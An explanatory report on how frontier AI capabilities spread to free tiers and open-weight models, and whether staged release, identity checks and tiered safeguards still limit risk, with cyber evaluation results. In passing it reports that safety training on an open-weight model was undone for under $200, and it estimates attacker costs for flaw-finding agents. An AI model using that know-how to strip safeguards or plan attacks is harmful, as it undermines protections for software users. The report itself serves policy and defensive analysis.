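# How fast frontier AI capabilities spread to free products, and whether staged access can still control risk

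## What are staged release, identity checks and tiered safeguards?

Staged release, identity checks and tiered safeguards are ways for AI developers to control who can use a model and what it will do for them. Developers apply them mostly to frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. These models may help with harmful work that earlier tools could not do, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software or handling a dangerous pathogen. All three methods restrict only the developer's own model, so people who are turned away can use a similar one if another organisation offers it without restrictions.

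Staged release has faced the problem of replication since it began. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small San Francisco laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs. It published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called its weights). It withheld the rest because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. According to OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. By then students at Brown University had replicated GPT-2 and published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible, and the software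 company Salesforce had released a large language model of its own. OpenAI acknowledged in November that larger models had come out since August, but it kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

Withholding a model can prevent only its marginal risk, which is the risk its release would add beyond what people can already do with other available tools. That risk falls once a similar model is public, so it depends heavily on the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wider availability in a free product, a rival's product or a download, for example. For GPT-2 the lag was under nine months, and it seems to have mattered little, since OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. The lag matters more now. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities when Anthropic withheld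 it in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that such capabilities would spread before long.

### What each control needs

Staged release means giving a model first to a small group and then to wider groups, with time for testing or defence in between. It depends on somebody using that time well. There is no standard interval. Solaiman (2023) observed in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that serious research into a system's social effects takes weeks or months, sometimes years. A leak can also end the interval early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

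OpenAI's nine-month delay produced decent evidence about the risk but no adequate defence against it. OpenAI shared the unreleased GPT-2 with four research partners, one of which, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and this small gap made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector of machine-written text would probably have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be usable, but the one it released in November was about 95% accurate.

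The interval has a more definite use in cybersecurity. If defenders get a flaw-finding model before attackers can easily obtain one, they can use the head start to repair the flaws. A delay of a few months could help a lot there, since a software maker can often ship a fix within weeks. The same delay could be of little help in biology, because a new vaccine usually takes much longer to develop, test and distribute.

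Know-your-customer checks verify who a user is, and sometimes what the user wants the model for. The name comes from banking. The security practitioner Helton explains in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that US law made banks liable for what malicious customers did with their money, so banks tie every account to a real identity before they open it. These checks require a provider who can refuse a user at the start or cut one off later. In practice, that means a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, where the provider can monitor, restrict or withdraw it.

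Few developers screen every user. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for screening only users with "high output needs" and limits how often people can send requests. Checks can also widen access, as in trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users a stronger model or one that refuses less. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is an example. By June 2026 the leading laboratories were converging on this approach for their most cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

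Tiered safeguards are refusals, filters and monitoring whose strictness depends on the user's access level or the model's capability. They require a way to sort users or requests, and Anthropic has done both with a single model. When it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, it had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on some risky topics. It also let a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers use Claude Mythos 5, which 9to5Google, quoting the company, described as the same model with "safeguards lifted in some areas."

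Sorting requests is harder. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively, so they also catch some harmless questions. A request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether the sender wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. Knowing who the sender is helps, so tiered safeguards in cybersecurity tend to rely on identity checks.

### From internal use to downloadable weights

A developer can restrict a model to its own staff, or widen access to vetted partners, then paying customers, then users of the free tier. The free tier lets people use a hosted product without paying, usually with limits. Open-weight models offer the widest access, since anyone can download, run and modify their parameters.

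| Who has access | Staged release | Identity checks | Tiered safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | All later stages still open | Employment and internal permissions | Developer sets them; outsiders cannot test them |
| Vetted partners | Developer can pause or reverse the expansion | Strong: named people and organisations | Developer can relax them for legitimate work |
| Paying customers | Developer can still withdraw the model | Partial: billing details, with fuller checks for extra access | Refusals, filters, monitoring and usage limits |
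| Free-tier users | Developer can still withdraw the model | Weak: often little more than an email address | The same tools, but a banned user can open a new account |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Over for that model | None that the developer can enforce | Users can remove them |

As access widens from vetted partners to the free tier, the provider mainly loses knowledge of who the user is, but it can still see requests, limit their number and change the filters overnight. Limiting access to vetted partners is also imperfect, since, as Solaiman points out, an approved user can share a screen or a password. Developers seem unwilling to extend extra trust to free users. For example, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers vetted security professionals three levels of access, but only if they are paying customers.

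Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. None of this works on a copy that someone has downloaded. The developer can ask for names before sharing the file, but recipients can pass it on. Solaiman considers such gating unreliable, though still something of a barrier. Downloaded copies keep the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but removing them is cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

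Running a large model after downloading it takes hardware that few people own. *Beyond Release* (2025) makes the general point that access depends on resources and usability as well as on what a developer formally makes available. But people can rent the hardware from a cloud company, so this obstacle is smaller than it looks.

### Three routes to the public

A company can release its own capability in stages, from restricted access to a general product and eventually to its free tier. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic went from a model for selected organisations to the general release of Fable 5 in less than three months. In a staged release, the developer chooses the date and the safeguards, and it can change its mind. It can also hold back part of the capability. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*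 (2026) reported that when Anthropic updated both models in September, Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

A rival may instead match the capability in its own hosted product. The rival can still apply controls, but the original developer doesn't set them, and users with bad intentions will choose whichever provider checks least. The original developer can only try to persuade the rival to tighten its controls, but a government could regulate it. Either might work, because a host can change its rules at any time.

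An open-weight model may also match the model under staged release. Every group able to publish such a model then has to be persuaded beforehand to hold it back, because one release is enough to make the capability public. This nearly worked in 2019. OpenAI talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and several other laboratories held back their larger models. A student in Munich who had intended to publish a copy decided against it after discussions with researchers, but a group at Brown published its version anyway.

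Rivals on either of the last two routes can save work through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The open-weight route is the only irreversible one. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) notes that there is no "undo" function. The developer can take down the original file, but existing copies keep working. If it discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people exploiting the flaw have every reason not to. Users can also train the model further and add harmful skills, so even a careful safety test before release is weak evidence about what people will be running a year later.

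How long this route takes therefore matters most for access controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only several months behind the frontier, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says less than a year on prominent benchmarks. These estimates describe general ability, and the lag can differ by subject. If a developer leaves sensitive biology texts out of the training data, for instance, an open-weight model might match last year's frontier at programming but know less about pathogens.

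### Where the ideas came from

OpenAI first announced that it was withholding the full GPT-2, without a plan to release it in stages, and then recast the decision as a "staged release" in May 2019, according to MIT Technology Review. Some researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt.

Shevlane (2022) made a more fundamental criticism in *Structured Access*, arguing that OpenAI had chosen the wrong kind of control. A trained model is both a file people can copy and a tool people can use, and GPT-2's staged release controlled only the file. Partial disclosure can't allow the good uses while blocking the bad ones. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news. Shevlane's other example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because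 its output was often offensive. Users could either get nothing out of it or find a substitute for the missing code online and get everything.

Shevlane proposed letting people use a model without giving them its file. OpenAI was already doing something similar with GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, letting approved users reach it only through an online interface. The company sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case. Shevlane called this approach structured access and divided its methods into use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering the model or rebuilding it without the restrictions. Shevlane compared this to how laboratories that print DNA to order screen the orders first. The two fields differ, however, because someone who gets dangerous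 biological advice from a model may still have to get past a DNA supplier, while an attacker with a working software exploit often needs only an internet connection.

Structured access protects a model against its users. The reproduction controls that Shevlane lists, such as secrecy about the training code, defences against theft and quotas on queries, make copying harder, but they don't stop a competitor from training a comparable model independently, as happened with GPT-2.

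Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and had since moved to the AI company Hugging Face, proposed six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, to replace the choice between open and closed. More open releases make outside research easier and misuse harder to control, while more closed releases concentrate power in the few companies able to build such systems. Solaiman found that large companies had mostly become more closed since GPT-2, and that open releases came largely from groups founded on the principle of openness.

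Seger and colleagues then asked when a developer should refuse to publish a model's weights at all. They argued that open publication of ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers, because many people find flaws and fixes spread. They expected it to help attackers more with highly capable models, whose flaws take longer to study and whose fixes are hard to push out to everyone. Their advice was to keep some models closed "at least initially", until society has become more resilient, and to use staged release and structured access in the meantime. This assumes that the developer decides when the initial period ends.

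European rules now include staged access and reflect its limits. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, gives staged access as an example of a suitable safeguard. Under this approach, a developer starts with vetted users, expands access gradually and does not publish the model's weights at the start. The same document asks developers to protect their models against theft, but it exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would have no reason to steal it.

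## How soon do frontier capabilities reach free and cheap products?

The capabilities of a hosted frontier model now tend to reach a free or much cheaper product within one to four months. The lag looks shorter if one counts from when free users get a model with the frontier model's family name, because companies often give them a small model under that name well before they get the same capabilities. In the table, "name" means free users got a model from the same family, and "scores" means the free or cheaper product came close to the original on tests.

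| Capability | First paid release | First free or cheap equivalent | Offered by | Basis | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | GPT-4o on the free tier, 13 May 2024 | OpenAI | Scores | 426 |
| Long reasoning (o1-preview) | 12 September 2024 | Free R1 chatbot, 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | Scores | 130 |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | Free Deep Research, 14 February 2025 | Perplexity | Same function, lower score | 12 |
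| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Free tier, same day | OpenAI | Name | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, 5 May 2026 | OpenAI | Name | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, announced 6 August 2026 | OpenAI | Name | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's factual accuracy | 9 July 2026 | GPT-6 Luna at about 1% of the cost, 22 September 2026 | OpenAI | Scores | 75 |
| Claude Fable 5's coding | June 2026 | GPT-6 Sol at about 20% of the cost, 22 September 2026 | OpenAI | Scores | 84 to 113 |
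| GPT-6 | 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Luna on the free tier, 8 October 2026 | OpenAI | Name | 35 |
| GPT-6 Astra's coding and office work | 3 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol at 20% of the token price, 29 September 2026 | OpenAI | Scores | 26 |

### The record up to 2025

Free ChatGPT accounts had no model as good as GPT-4 until OpenAI launched GPT-4o, 426 days after GPT-4 came out. OpenAI had put GPT-4 into ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month, and left free users on the older GPT-3.5. But some people could use GPT-4 without a subscription from the day it was released, because Microsoft confirmed that day that its free Bing chatbot was already running on it. They only had to get through Bing's waiting list.

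OpenAI's next big advance was o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese lab DeepSeek offered a similar model, R1, in a free chatbot 130 days later. R1 was about as good at mathematics and coding as the finished o1, which OpenAI had released 46 days earlier. Eleven days after R1 appeared, OpenAI let free users try a small reasoning model of its own, o3-mini.

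The deep research tool spread faster still. It searches the web for several minutes and then writes a report with citations. OpenAI first sold it only to subscribers paying $200 a month. Twelve days later, the search company Perplexity launched a similar tool that was free up to a daily limit. Perplexity's tool was somewhat weaker, scoring 21.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's. Google had been selling a similar tool since December 2024 and opened it to free users in March 2025. OpenAI gave its own free users a lighter version in April, 81 days after it launched the paid one.

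The lag apparently vanished with GPT-5, which OpenAI offered to every ChatGPT user on launch day (Edwards, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5 free to all ChatGPT users*). But free users had a small allowance, and ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, when they used it up. Edwards also called GPT-5 the first reasoning model that OpenAI had given free users, but they already had access to o3-mini.

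The launch still mattered for safety. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a "High" grade in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning version could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution. Its safeguards therefore had to work on the free tier from the first day.

### Six cases from 2026

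OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, is dated 23 April. Twelve days later, OpenAI began giving all users GPT-5.5 Instant, a version built for quick answers. GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, after a restricted preview that the US government had requested. On 6 August, OpenAI announced that Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, would become the default for free users. OpenAI released the largest GPT-6 model, Astra, first. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, only a limited set of organisations had Astra on 3 September. Notebookcheck reported that subscribers to the $20 Plus plan got it a day later, but only in the Work and Codex tools.

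News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) reported that free users would get GPT-6 Luna from 8 October. It is unclear how many did. OpenAI's pricing page listed unlimited chats with GPT-6 in October, but its help pages still named the older GPT-5.6 Luna as the free model in December. The 35 days in the table therefore run to 8 October, the date OpenAI announced, and some users may have waited longer.

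The time a cheaper model takes to match a frontier model's performance is a better guide to risk. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, 26 days after Astra, and described it as having "near-Astra intelligence" for coding, computer use and professional work. Customers paid a fifth as much per token (a word or part of a word). GPT-6 Luna matched the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, on factual accuracy 75 days after that model's release. The test used real conversations in which users had pointed out mistakes, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026).

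The same article has the clearest case of one company matching another. In September, OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-6 Sol scored 68.8% on DeepSWE, a coding test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on general sale since June, had a best score of 69.9%, but Sol cost about 80% less per task. Sol also matched Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released that month, on another coding test.

These results cover ordinary programming. A rival that matches Fable 5 at coding doesn't necessarily match the less restricted Mythos 5 at breaking into computers. Matching Fable 5 is some evidence that the rival is getting closer, since finding flaws in a program takes many of the same skills as writing the program. It would be much weaker evidence about the rival's abilities in biology.

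Small models from different companies are now close substitutes. *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 a few hours before OpenAI's October announcement, at a tenth of its predecessor's price. It also cites a composite intelligence ranking in which GPT-6 Luna came behind both Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. So DeepSeek had a small model at least as good as Luna no more than 16 days after Luna first went on sale. If OpenAI had withdrawn Luna that week, people would have had at least two alternatives.

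### What free users get

Free ChatGPT had much looser usage limits at the end of 2026 than at the start. In March, free users could send 10 messages every five hours, according to Zenken's *ChatGPT Usage Limits* (2026). OpenAI removed the cap on text in August, according to its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and added a Think button that gives the model more time for hard questions. The comparison below draws on the release notes and two OpenAI help pages, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*.

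| Feature | Free plan, December 2026 | Paid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages | Unlimited, subject to abuse safeguards | Limits on the stronger models |
| Model in ordinary chat | Luna | GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.2; Astra on Pro and business plans |
| Extra reasoning | Think button, which still uses Luna | Medium and High on Plus; higher settings on Pro |
| Codex, the coding agent | GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-sized model | Astra and smaller models |
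| Scheduled tasks | Three at a time, each at most once a day | Plus and Pro users can also set events, such as a new email, to start a task |
| Files, images and data analysis | Separate caps | Higher caps |

Free users can also search the web. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026) reports that they have limited access to deep research, which cost $200 a month when it was new. The strongest models remain paid, with some exceptions. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI offered 100,000 academic researchers free use of its most advanced models.

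### Why a model's name can mislead

A claim that GPT-6 is free can mislead readers because free users get Luna, not Astra, the model OpenAI launched as GPT-6 in September. Paying users who select "GPT-6" in the chat menu normally get Sol, though the menu doesn't show the variant's name. The family name can also obscure the use of an older model. In June 2026 OpenAI gave free users GPT-5.5 Instant for quick answers, but their reasoning model was GPT-5 Thinking Mini, from a family launched ten months earlier.

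The amount of computation behind each answer also differs. A reasoning model usually does better when it can work longer, and providers charge for the extra time. GPT-6 Luna matched GPT-5.6 Sol on factual accuracy only at Luna's higher effort settings. Free users can press Think, but they can't choose among those settings, so they may not get the performance OpenAI measured.

ChatGPT may also change models mid-session. OpenAI said that in the GPT-5.5 period it switched Plus subscribers to a mini version after 160 messages in three hours, until the limit reset. Someone testing what a plan can do might therefore be testing two models without noticing.

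A full model name may refer to more than one model. From August, OpenAI ran one version of GPT-5.6 Luna in ordinary chat and an earlier one in Codex and Work, and had to distinguish them by month in its safety report. A newer name also doesn't guarantee a stronger model. 凤凰网 reported that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar scores in the composite ranking, and that some developers preferred GPT-5.6 Sol.

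OpenAI still treats free models as potentially dangerous. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the first Instant model it treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, had come out only nine weeks earlier. OpenAI has since given the same grade to both versions of Luna offered to free users. The grade is partly precautionary and covers a wide range of ability, so a model graded High can still be far weaker than Astra.

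### Which limits hinder misuse

The cap on text messages probably never did much to prevent misuse. A banned or rationed user can open another account, and some harmful requests need only a few good answers. The main worry is biology, where someone asking how to grow a pathogen wants accurate advice and help when a step fails, and can get both as text. Unlimited messages make it easier to keep asking. The model's accuracy and the provider's filters matter more than which tools the free product lacks, although the person still has to do the laboratory work.

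Tool limits matter more in cybersecurity. An attacker would want an agent that can read a large program, run code, see what fails and try again, perhaps thousands of times. Free chat is poorly suited to that. Codex is much better suited, and it gives free users Terra, which ranks above Luna in the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Terra as High in cybersecurity too. Codex is therefore a better guide to the free tier's cyber risk than ordinary chat.

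Usage caps on agents slow large-scale abuse. OpenAI estimated that in five hours, a Plus subscriber using Work and Codex could send 5 to 45 messages to Astra or 350 to 3,000 to the small model, GPT-6 Luna, about 70 times as many. A patient attacker with a difficult target might still prefer a few attempts with Astra, while someone running simple attacks on many targets would prefer Luna.

Anyone who wants more than the caps allow can pay for it. Developers sell access through an API, which lets other software send requests automatically, and charge by the token. Paying users leave a billing record, which free users may not, but at current prices the cost itself deters few people.

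### How fast prices have fallen

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $0.55 per million tokens read and $2.19 per million written, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1. The price of roughly that level of reasoning had fallen about 27-fold in the 130 days since o1-preview was released.

OpenAI's prices fell quickly in 2026. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on its developer forum, gives Astra's price as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports prices of $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. Sol and Luna each cost at most half as much as their GPT-5.6 versions had.

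At those list prices, using an agent to search 1,000 programs for flaws would cost an attacker $15,000 with Astra, $3,000 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $150 with GPT-6 Luna, assuming the agent reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 for each program. Luna would presumably find fewer flaws, but criminals who couldn't afford to use Astra could easily pay for it.

The price of a fixed level of capability falls at very different rates for different tasks. For factual accuracy, it fell about a hundredfold in 75 days. Cheaper tokens account for a 40-fold drop from GPT-5.6 Sol's prices of $4 and $20. The rest presumably came from shorter answers or from caching, which discounts text the model has already processed. For coding and office work at Astra's level, the price per token fell only fivefold, but in 26 days.

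Some comparisons between companies' models overstate the cheaper model's advantage. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-6 Sol scored 60.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 60.3%, but Opus 5 cost roughly five times as much. Sol was using one of its highest effort settings and Opus 5 a medium one, so Opus 5 could perhaps have scored higher for more money. The comparison was fairer on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, where Sol beat Opus 5 at its maximum setting and cost 9% as much.

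### How many people use the free products

OpenAI said in August 2026 that ChatGPT had 1 billion weekly users. By October it had over 1.2 billion, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6向免费用户开放，ChatGPT新增交互界面* (2026). Both figures include subscribers. News Wire reported that people in New Zealand, a country of just over five million, were sending almost 10 million messages a day.

At this scale, rare misuse can still involve many people. If one user in a million wanted help with a serious crime, ChatGPT would have about 1,200 such users every week, and OpenAI would have to find them among more than a billion others. A trusted-access programme with a few thousand named members is much easier to watch.

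### What the table shows, and whom it leaves out

The table gives only limited support to the idea that free access keeps speeding up. Most of the apparent acceleration comes from GPT-4, and the Bing chatbot makes even that case doubtful. Since GPT-5, OpenAI's free users have waited longer for each new family name, from 0 days to 12, 28 and then 35. The lags based on scores are more worrying for access controls, because in all three cases from 2026 a much cheaper product came close to a recent leading model in under four months.

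The table includes a capability only once somebody has matched it, which makes the typical lag look shorter than it is. For example, Astra had not reached ChatGPT's free tier by early December, three months after its launch, but the table has no row for that wait or for Mythos 5's restricted cyber abilities.

The sample also favours famous launches and companies that publish dated announcements. OpenAI accounts for most of the rows, and Google has none from 2026, although it launched Gemini 4 Argon in the same week that OpenAI made GPT-6 free. This bias can instead make the lag look longer than it is, since a little-known product may match a frontier model months before anyone compares the two. The tests are also a poor guide to biological risk because they measure coding, office work and factual accuracy. A cheap model that equals an expensive one on all of these could be much worse, or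 just as good, at helping someone handle a pathogen.

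## How far behind are the models anyone can download?

On most measures, the best open-weight models in 2026 were three to seven months behind the frontier, but they were eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions developers couldn't study in advance. This lag matters more for access controls than the wait for a free product does, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded model.

### Measuring the lag day by day

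The research group Epoch AI has estimated the lag several times. It combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4 scores 126 on this index and GPT-5 scores 150. For its May 2026 estimate, the group went through the same steps for every day from 1 January to 28 May:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
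2. Compare it with past frontier models, meaning those that had the highest score of all when they came out.
3. Find the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the open one.
4. Count the days since that date.

The lag is the average of a daily count that rises by one each day without a better open model and drops when one arrives.

The third step needs a definition of "significantly", because the scores are uncertain and depend partly on which benchmarks people happened to run. Epoch AI resampled its full collection of results at random, so that some came up more than once and others not at all, and recalculated every model's score from each draw. It treated an open model as having plausibly caught up if that model beat the frontier model in at least 5% of the draws, which is a generous threshold.

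The choice of rule can change the lag for Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. By score alone, K2.6 matched the frontier of 17 November, 154 days before its release. If it beat Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of the draws, it matched the frontier of 10 December or later, the day before GPT-5.2 took the lead, and the lag falls to 131 days or less.

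Over the whole period, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. The open models were 8 index points behind on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that the lag since January 2023 averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The lag may have grown since then, but the difference between 3.5 and four months is weak evidence of that, because the interval includes four and the earlier estimate used a slightly different method, measuring the delay at each score instead of on each day. The lag also varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

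A simpler method is to measure the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score on a benchmark and an open-weight model doing the same. *How far behind are open models?* applies this to 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions aren't freely available. By this measure, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and it has grown since.

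The newest general estimate is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Because these lags differ so much, the overall lag can depend heavily on whether one or two companies keep publishing their weights.

### The lag in cybersecurity

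General scores are only a rough guide to hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures it directly, and in July 2026 it published its first estimate of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does, with five attempts at each. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. AISI considered V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The newsletter Import AI (2026) interpreted the same results less favourably, placing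 V4-Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which was more than eight months older than V4-Pro.

The institute also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the cyber frontier even when it was new.

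GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, 131 days after Opus 4.6 (5 February) and 204 days after Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025). Those gaps give AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. AISI's unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown lags of 6 to 10 months. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a comparison solved every time, the cost per task was $6.12 for GLM-5.2, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and $0.28 for V4-Pro, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro's attacks were weaker, but an attacker could run it about 70 times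 for the price of one full-length Opus run.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 on different tasks and got a similar result for hacking. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model's cyber ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, and its overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was 187 days older. So GLM-5.2 was probably closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

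CAISI borrowed its method from school testing, where examiners use exam results to estimate both the students' ability and the questions' difficulty. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when the two are equal. CAISI estimates both from the models' results and converts them to a scale on which a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead would solve it about 91% of the time.

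Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed GLM-5.2 by a month, and the two institutes tested it together before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a clear advance on GLM-5.2. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

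K3 was much further behind on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. It scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best US models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 never did.

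In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch's index method to cyber benchmarks. The best open-weight model by then was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro later that month and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. AISI compared it with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted users, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two did about equally well, though neither completed the institute's hardest network. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reported that one network had real-time antivirus on every machine, and that a successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. AISI had switched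 off Mythos 5's safeguards, so refusals to attack don't explain the similar results.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 137 days before K3.1 Pro. The release of K3.1 Pro's weights was planned for 148 days after Mythos 5, a lag of just under five months. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same since July.

K3.1 Pro did this well even though Moonshot had tried to make it worse at hacking. The company had removed cyber-related data from its training while keeping general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Outsiders can't measure the effect of the removal without a version trained on that data. But general programming skill evidently helps a lot with hacking. Removing data might work better in biology, where more of the dangerous knowledge is specialised.

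| Source | Published | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 if the open model must score higher |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 |
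| AISI | July 2026 | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2's cyber ability | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2's overall ability | 6 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
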